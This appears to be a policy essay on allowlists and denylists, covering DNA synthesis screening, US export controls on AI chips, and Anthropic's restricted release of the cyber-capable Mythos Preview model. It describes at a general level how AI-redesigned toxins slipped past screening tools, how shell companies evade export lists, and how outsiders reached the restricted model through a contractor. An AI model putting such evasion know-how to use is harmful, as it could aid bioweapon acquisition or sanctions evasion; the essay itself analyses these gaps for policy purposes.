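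Such a database is itself sensitive, since a complete catalogue of dangerous sequences would help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT in 2019, therefore encrypts both the database and the customer's order and compares them in encrypted form. This also keeps customers' trade secrets, such as what a drug company is working on, from the supplier.

Under the 2010 guidance, companies looked for sequences of concern as short as 200 nucleotides, and the newest US rules lower this to 50. A shorter threshold makes it harder to hide a dangerous sequence in small pieces, but short sequences are more likely to match one by chance.

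### AI-redesigned proteins

Both kinds of list become less reliable if someone can change a protein's sequence while keeping its function, which AI protein-design tools make easier. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, give a harmless example, an AI-designed protein that fluoresces although its sequence is only 58% identical to that of its nearest known relative. Screening software that relies on sequence similarity can miss a toxin redesigned to a comparable degree.

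In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025) used openly available AI software to generate variants of hazardous proteins, then ran them through the screening tools that DNA suppliers use. There were more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The tools could not detect them reliably. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* makes the stronger claim that most of the redesigned toxins might have got through.

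The researchers then spent ten months working quietly with the industry on an update, which went to DNA suppliers around the world before the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The updated tools were much better at detecting the variants most likely to work like the original proteins, but still missed a small fraction of them.

The researchers ran the whole experiment on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the variants would have been toxic. Missing a variant that no longer works does no harm, and flagging one is a false alarm. The raw number of variants that got through therefore overstated the danger, and the detection rate among variants likely to work is the better measure. But the researchers had to predict which variants would work, and a single working toxin among those missed could matter.

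The updated tools have since done fairly well on a harder test. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four of them on redesigned proteins broken into shorter fragments. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz, who works at Microsoft and also took part in the earlier study, still considers it urgent to develop other approaches to screening.

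Ranum would recognise this arms race, in which the defenders were lucky to find the hole themselves and have ten months to fix it before publishing. They may not get that head start next time. Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent in a benchmark outperformed the median human expert on a set of tasks that included evading synthesis screening. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also sees a challenge in predicting which future synthetic proteins could be harmful. The update addressed variants of proteins already known to be dangerous, but a new kind of toxin may have no relative on the list.

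One proposal is to watermark AI-generated designs so that suppliers can tell where they came from. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could trust an order more if the watermark showed that the design came from a tool with good safeguards. But an attacker could use a tool that adds no watermark, so a missing watermark would mean little unless most legitimate designs had one.

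### The 1918 influenza test

Customer checks should help when the sequence check fails, because a stranger with no laboratory looks equally suspicious whatever the sequence is. Esvelt (2024), a biologist at MIT, told a US Senate committee about a test of how well suppliers controlled access. With the FBI's approval, Esvelt's team ordered DNA fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies. The buyer used a pseudonym and had no ties to influenza research, but 36 of the companies shipped the fragments.

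The Genetic Literacy Project (2024) adds that the orders came in the name of an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Only one company recognised a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

Of the 13 IGSC members in the test, all of which had agreed to screen orders, 12 shipped the DNA, compared with 24 of the 25 other firms. The sample is too small for that difference to be meaningful. The result suggests that getting every supplier to join the consortium would not have solved the problem, at least given how members applied its protocol at the time. The test measured only whether companies shipped the DNA, so it doesn't show how often they missed the sequence and how often they spotted it but trusted the customer.

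Companies usually question a customer's purpose only after the software flags a sequence, so an attacker who gets past the software never faces the harder questions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software flags 90% of dangerous orders and the customer check stops 80% of the attackers it examines. Together they stop 72%. If a new design technique cuts the software's detection rate to 20%, they stop only 16%. A company that fully vetted every customer would still stop 80%, provided that its staff could be as thorough with everyone as with a few. But it would have to run a full background check on every student who wants a harmless piece of DNA.

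Esvelt put only part of the blame on the suppliers. Companies that screen carefully also have reason to complain, because they bear costs that their competitors can avoid. Several large American suppliers, including Twist and Ginkgo, have endorsed legislation to make screening compulsory.

### The rules in late 2026

For most of this history the US government only gave advice. The 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened, but the executive order of May 2025 called for it to be revised or replaced. The White House issued the resulting National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It covers RNA as well as DNA and takes effect in stages until October 2027.

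Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from an "Adherent Supplier". According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish a list of these suppliers. To be listed, a company must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and it must perform know-your-customer checks. It must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

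The government rejected an allowlist of customers in 2010 and has thus now adopted one of suppliers. That makes sense by Schneier's test of how many people are supposed to get in. There are far fewer companies selling DNA than scientists buying it, so officials are much more likely to keep the list complete.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a new machine will have to refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy leaves a gap for older machines. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language news report, quotes Gronvall as warning that many are already in laboratories and that manufacturers are encouraged, but not obliged, to buy them back or replace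 them.

NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and will test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. Under the 2024 framework, companies mostly vouched for their own screening. The 1918 test is a good reason for the change, because nearly all the consortium members in it had shipped despite their shared protocol. NIST may not be able to do all this. Its duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, told reporters that it has a lot to do in a short time.

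The policy's largest gap is private research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a would-be attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant. The policy will help against such an attacker mainly if suppliers find it easier to screen everyone than to run two systems. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the requirements to the private market, but neither is law.

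Britain and the European Union also combine the two checks. Epstein and colleagues describe the UK's guidance of October 2024, under which suppliers verify every customer's identity and ask for evidence of legitimate use when an order contains a sequence of concern. Suppliers also ask regular customers to update their details every 18 months. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, note that this guidance is voluntary. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would go further than the American policy by binding every company that sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

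| | Legal force in late 2026 | Sequence check | Customer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy in stages until October 2027; applies to purchases by federally funded life scientists | Required for approved suppliers | Required for approved suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | Recommended | Recommended |
| European Union | Proposed law | Would be required | Would be required for sequences of concern |

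China has no national screening policy, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, which gives foreign companies a commercial reason to meet American standards.

While only some suppliers screen, it matters how easily an attacker can identify the others, because one careless supplier is enough. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim to have more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. They also want to keep attackers uncertain about which companies might let an order through. The new American list works against this, because scientists need to see which suppliers have approval, and anyone else who reads the list can see which companies are missing.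 Some of those companies may screen well, but the list would still narrow an attacker's search.

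## Exports of AI chips: banned buyers and approved buyers

An American company that sells AI chips abroad must check what the buyer has ordered, who the buyer is, who owns the buyer, where the chips are going and what the buyer will do with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these export rules and since 2022 has used them to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for training and running AI models.

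For most buyers outside China, the rules have worked as a denylist. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to replace it with something close to a worldwide allowlist, but the Trump administration abandoned the plan in May, two days before most of it was due to apply.

### How the lists fit together

If a cloud company in Malaysia orders several thousand Nvidia chips, the exporter first consults the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items by their technical properties. It covers AI chips whose performance exceeds certain thresholds. The main measure is "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of nearly 16,000.

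Whether a listed item needs a licence depends partly on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, from close allies to those under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. It has mostly reviewed applications to send advanced chips to the embargoed group under a "presumption of denial", refusing them unless it has a good reason to agree. Since November 2023, advanced chips have also needed a licence if they are going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those embargoed countries, wherever the company operates.

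The exporter also checks the buyer's name against the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in 1997 to identify foreign organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and later extended it to those acting against American security or foreign policy interests. Its *Entity List FAQs* (2016) explain that each entry has its own terms. Some entries require a licence for every item under American jurisdiction and others only for certain items, but the usual policy is again a presumption of denial.

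A sale to a buyer who passes all these checks may still need a licence under a catch-all clause. For example, an exporter who knows that goods will go into a missile or biological weapons programme must apply for one, whether or not the customer is on a list. Because such clauses depend heavily on what the exporter knows, BIS publishes "red flags" that should prompt further checks, such as a customer who shares an address with a listed company.

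Validated End-User status is an allowlist. A foreign company goes through vetting once, and American exporters can then send it specified items without applying for a licence each time. BIS extended the scheme to data centres in October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) says the aim is to export the equipment data centres need quickly and reliably. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license exception expanded* adds that operators must meet high standards of physical and computer security.

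A company without this status can still apply for individual licences, so the main disadvantage is lost time, which can be considerable. When BIS decided in August 2025 to withdraw the status from the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, it expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year.

BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for certain exports by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without a published rule or public comment. Nvidia received one in August 2022 covering sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, about six weeks before BIS published general rules. Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell below the published thresholds, and designed another, the H20, after BIS tightened the thresholds in 2023. In April 2025 BIS sent a letter requiring a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a charge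 of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the government said it would grant the licences.

These letters can close a gap in a list of items much faster than a new rule can. But other exporters may not hear of a letter unless the recipient announces it, as Nvidia did to its shareholders. A competitor with a similar chip may also be free to sell it until it gets its own letter. In June 2026, the government also issued a directive to a single AI developer, Anthropic.

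### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required authorisation to export advanced chips anywhere. It placed countries in three tiers, which would have determined how easily buyers there could get authorisation.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan. Companies based there could buy chips for use there with few restrictions. The bottom tier consisted of the arms-embargoed group and Macau, where BIS would continue to refuse most applications. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India, were in the middle tier. Each of them could normally import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million by the end of 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could get up to about 1,700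 H100s a year without a licence, and those did not count towards the national cap.

Data centre operators could get around the cap by becoming one of two new kinds of Validated End User. A "universal" user, based in a top-tier country, could build data centres in most of the world with a single approval. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A "national" user could be based in a middle-tier country and could buy the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips over two years. Both had to meet security standards. The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, but only for certain advanced models whose developers had not published the weights.

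The main argument for this design was that it didn't rely on BIS to identify smugglers. A shell company registered in Malaysia last week isn't on any denylist, but under the Diffusion Rule it would have needed a licence for any large order. If it got one by deception, the national cap would still have limited how many chips could be smuggled through that country. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule also aimed to give buyers and countries access to the best American technology as a reward for accepting security measures. A denylist gives an honest company little reason to improve its security, because the company can already buy the chips.

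The exemption for small orders weakened this protection, since ten shell companies could together have ordered up to 17,000 H100s without a licence. To prevent this, the exporter would have had to notice that the companies were connected, which is also the difficulty with a denylist.

Critics objected that the rule burdened honest buyers and American allies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the later rules, describes protests from industry and partner governments. When BIS abandoned the rule, it said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Opponents also feared that these countries would buy Chinese chips instead, which would cost American companies sales without reducing anyone's computing power for long. Supporters replied that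 Chinese manufacturers could not make enough advanced chips even for domestic customers.

The disagreement therefore depends on how soon buyers could find another supplier and how much smuggling goes through companies that BIS doesn't know about. The rule never operated, so it provided no evidence on either question.

Abandoning the Diffusion Rule also caused legal confusion. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026. The rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to a different section of the regulations, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that exporters asked BIS whether the old requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that BIS answered on 31 May 2026,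 a year after the announcement, that it did. By then, some exporters may have acted as if it did not.

### Smugglers and shell companies

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China, and estimates rely on very different methods. Criminal cases give the most reliable lower bound. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that one network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. Its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Such cases are of little use for estimating the total because they cover only people who got caught.

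In July 2025 the *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist tried to include smuggling that leaves no such evidence. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

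At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $4.2 billion, which is close to what the newspaper's figure would come to over a year. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the two estimates cover different periods and the $30,000 price is an assumption. Smuggling at the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range would be a minor problem that ordinary enforcement might contain, but several hundred thousand smuggled chips would be a serious failure of the controls.

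Shell companies are especially useful for evading a list of names. Until September 2025, an Entity List entry covered a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore create a new subsidiary and try to buy through it. Acting as a front for a listed company was already illegal, but the exporter had to realise what was happening.

BIS has tried to make evasion harder by listing some addresses as well as names, so that exporters need a licence to deal with anyone who trades from a listed address. The rule covers a new company in the same office, but not one that rents a room elsewhere. In its FAQs, BIS tells exporters to treat addresses with small differences as a match, such as "Queens Street" for "Queens Road".

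The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the affiliates rule, automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed entities owned 50% or more of, directly or indirectly. The rule added listed entities' shares together, so it covered a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another. If a listed company owned half of a second company, and the second owned half of a third, the restrictions applied to all three.

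The affiliates rule added a definition to the list of names, which moved work from the government to exporters. BIS had complained that it had to keep publishing new rules to add subsidiaries. Under the affiliates rule, exporters had to research who owned their customers and could be liable even for good-faith mistakes. BIS acknowledged that its public screening list would no longer be complete and that ownership records are hard to get in some countries. An exporter who could not establish a customer's ownership had to resolve the doubt, find an exception or apply for a licence.

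Companies could still have evaded the rule. A listed firm's 49% stake in a company would have been only a red flag, though BIS could have added that company to the list by name. A listed firm could also have had a trusted friend own all of a shell company on paper. The rule also didn't cover subsidiaries of companies that BIS had never listed.

The affiliates rule applied for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced the same day that it was suspending its controls on 16 American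 organisations for another two months, to carry out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks.

### Listings that nobody published

A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. The restrictions apply only after Commerce publishes the names. In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that Commerce had held off publishing the names of many Chinese companies.

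The committee had approved adding DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that at least 75 of the Chinese entities worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. The Commerce Department had published no additions to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had added 140 entities in a single rule in December 2024. Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions with China. BIS did not directly explain the gap, but said it used many tools, including the Entity List, every day.

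The sources were anonymous, but public records show the gap in publication. A serious argument for the delay is that publishing 100 names could have hurt the United States more than it helped, because China supplies most of the rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need and has restricted their export in earlier disputes. China's foreign ministry condemned the Entity List as an abuse of national security, and Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the reported delay a positive signal for relations.

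Listing DeepSeek would have affected its supply of AI chips less than the headlines suggested, because exporters already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to it as a company headquartered in China. The delay probably mattered more for obscure companies and ordinary goods. One of Reuters' sources said that some of the unlisted companies had supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland. An American supplier might not know what such a customer does, and a denylist can't warn it about a company that officials have approved for listing but not publicly named.

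Other parts of the government kept adding companies to their lists. In June 2026 the Pentagon updated its separate list of Chinese military companies. *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the list includes Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Being listed mainly affects defence contracts and doesn't by itself trigger an export licence requirement, so another department can still treat a company on the list as an ordinary customer.

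In 2024, American officials began investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre firm spun off from a Chinese gaming business, had smuggled Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia put the firm on its own private "no sell" list in June 2025. BIS added it to the government's public denylist about 17 months later, on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The listing followed an uproar in Washington over news of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive.

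BIS listed six other entities with Megaspeed, all in Singapore, Thailand or Malaysia, so DeepSeek was not among them. One was Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The affiliates rule would probably have covered it automatically, but that rule was suspended, so BIS had to name it. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) also reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted whether the listing could stop sales of chips made outside the United States, because it lacked a footnote that earlier listings of this kind had included. BIS replied that its existing rules already covered those chips.

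### How a company gets off the list

A listed company can ask the committee to remove it or change its entry. It must write in English, give its reasons and include supporting documents. BIS reviews the request first, and the committee then has 30 days to consider it. A refusal is final. If the committee approves a removal, the restrictions continue until BIS publishes it.

A company can get off the list by changing the conduct that put it there. BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian network technology company, in February 2024 because the Egyptian government had used its products for mass web monitoring and censorship. Sandvine began to withdraw from dozens of countries, and BIS removed it that October. A company listed for a suspected risk of diversion has a harder task, because it has to show that it won't divert goods in future.

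The voting rules also favour restriction. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list. Approving a Validated End User likewise takes a unanimous vote, while withdrawing approval takes only a majority. This makes sense if officials think that wrongly admitting a buyer does more harm than wrongly refusing one. But as the unpublished listings show, Commerce can block an addition that the committee has approved by not publishing it.

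### The rules since January 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for China itself, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can read and write data, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for data centres are too powerful to qualify.

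Exporters must meet several other conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. Sales of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales to American customers, and may not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must run know-your-customer checks on anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must name remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. BIS expected only about 100 additional applications a year.

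The relaxation applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company could therefore get case-by-case review for chips sent to Shanghai, while its subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips. That looks odd if the aim is to deny Chinese companies computing power, but it gives American officials more control over the chips' route.

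In July 2026 the United States upgraded the United Arab Emirates, which the Diffusion Rule had put in its middle tier. The next large change, in November, tightened the rules again. The Commerce Department published it, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

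Part of the November rule covers rented chips. A Chinese company can use chips in a foreign data centre over the internet, so checking shipments to China doesn't stop this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, which makes it harder for operators to stay below the threshold by splitting a large customer between sites. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

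The other main part requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. The table compares how the three sets of rules would apply to several thousand H200s.

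| Buyer | Rules of late 2023 | Diffusion Rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish data centre company | No licence | Licence within a national cap, or approved status | No licence, unless it provides a lot of computing power to Chinese customers |
| Thai data centre company | No licence | Licence within a national cap, or approved status | Licence, case by case |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence, with refusal likely | Licence, with refusal likely | Licence, with refusal likely |
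| Company in China | Licence, with refusal likely | Licence, with refusal likely | Licence, case by case, with conditions |

For the five named countries, the November rule restores the Diffusion Rule's default without its national caps. An honest Thai company must now apply for permission because smugglers have used its region. Smugglers can still look for a country that isn't on the list, and the chips may reach China before BIS notices and adds that country. Congress may tighten the controls further, since lawmakers expect to attach several export bills, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence legislation.

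## Project Glasswing: a restricted model for chosen organisations

Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, the company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave the model to organisations it had chosen, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

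### What the model could do

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. It described three cases that developers had already fixed. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In the third case, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

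For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, short codes that commit it to the details without revealing them. This hid the details from attackers, but in April it also prevented outsiders from checking most of the claim.

The best early check came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners*, one of them has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. The simulations can't show how the model would do against a company whose staff are trying to stop it.

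Mozilla's use of the model was closer to ordinary defensive work. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Anthropic also cites two academic benchmarks on which Mythos Preview came first, but it had supported the development of both, which makes them weaker independent evidence.

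Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, has been the most persistent sceptic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity traces 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of them. Garrity concludes that the evidence doesn't support the talk of danger. But one would also expect few exploited flaws if defenders heard about them first, and the figure can't show what attackers would have done with the model, because they were not supposed to have it.

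### Who got access

In its April announcement, Anthropic named eleven partners, all with headquarters in the United States: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It offered participants up to $100 million of free usage in total and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

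Partners were to use the model to defend their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure individual devices, and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points. These seem to be examples of likely work rather than a complete list of permitted uses. The main restriction was on who could use the model, and a penetration tester needs much the same help from it as a criminal hacker would.

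On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they are based in more than 15 countries and include suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic did not list the new organisations either, though members could identify themselves. A week later, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026) described the telecoms company BT as the first British firm to join publicly.

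The June announcement also gives the fullest public account of how Anthropic chose partners. They had in common that a successful attack on their code "could be catastrophic", and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic said that in later rounds it would prioritise essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers.

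Anthropic gave these reasons for its choices, but they fall well short of criteria that an applicant could check. It did not publish the security requirements, explain how it estimated the 100 million, or say how it ranked a water company against a browser maker. An organisation whose failure would affect 20 million people could not tell how far below the threshold it was.

In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the least restricted of three levels in an application-based programme (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

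### The unauthorised users

Later in April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of users in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission. They had reportedly gained access on 7 April, the day of the announcement, through the environment of an Anthropic contractor.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had gone further or affected its own systems. The other details came from Bloomberg's reporting, including the date, the size of the group and the claim that its members had not used the model for hacking. For these, Bloomberg relied largely on a source with an interest in making the episode sound harmless.

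If the reported date is right, the allowlist failed within a day. Vetting Microsoft or Cisco more carefully would not have helped, because the unauthorised users got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. The people who can reach a model include staff at every company that hosts, tests or evaluates it, and they go through a different process from the named partners, if they are vetted at all. The suspect in the anthrax case also had legitimate access, but a culture of anthrax has to be taken out of the building, whereas someone with a working login can use a model from anywhere.

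The episode seems to have done little damage. That may have been luck, because a criminal group with the same access would have had good reason to keep it secret.

### What the partners found, and what got fixed

By 22 May the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

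The later count is much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. That extrapolation is generous, since partners with a lot to report may have been the most likely to reply.

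Outsiders can't check the partners' figures or see how many flaws they have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, a German-language analysis, that flaws which companies like Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch don't appear in Anthropic's public records. Some indirect evidence suggests that partners were busy. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of that rise could come from other AI models, which were also improving.

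The open-source work is easier to track because Anthropic publishes a running count. The table gives the figures Anthropic (2026) reported for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
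| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, had fixed about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. A patch protects users only after they install it.

VulnCheck gives a lower number of fixes, 217. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats it. Both 217 and 629 come from Anthropic's website. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in its public ledger of individual findings, while the 629 are all the patches that Anthropic knows of. The ledger hides most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which could explain part of the gap. The larger number is probably the better estimate, but it supports Garrity's main complaint almost as well, because it is still tiny compared with the number of candidates.

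By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said at the time that the number was low partly because many of the reports were recent and some maintainers release fixes without announcing them. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. Several maintainers had asked it to slow down.

The backlog has grown since. On 8 October, Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months and that people had reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would have taken almost two more years. By 2 November, there were about 9,000 more candidates, and people had reviewed only a few hundred more.

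Anthropic responded by letting maintainers sign up for reports that no person had checked. The maintainer of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on a vast number of devices, received 45 such reports and had published 34 by early November. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still awaiting a verdict. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings were real flaws, but that figure covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, and it includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer won't fix. One project can't establish the true rate for unreviewed reports, but it does show that maintainers do the checking when Anthropic doesn't.

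### The case for a head start

The argument for restricting Mythos Preview is that defenders can use it to find and fix some of the flaws in their software before attackers get a similar model. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers can start using it at once, while defenders still have to find flaws, write patches and persuade users to install them.

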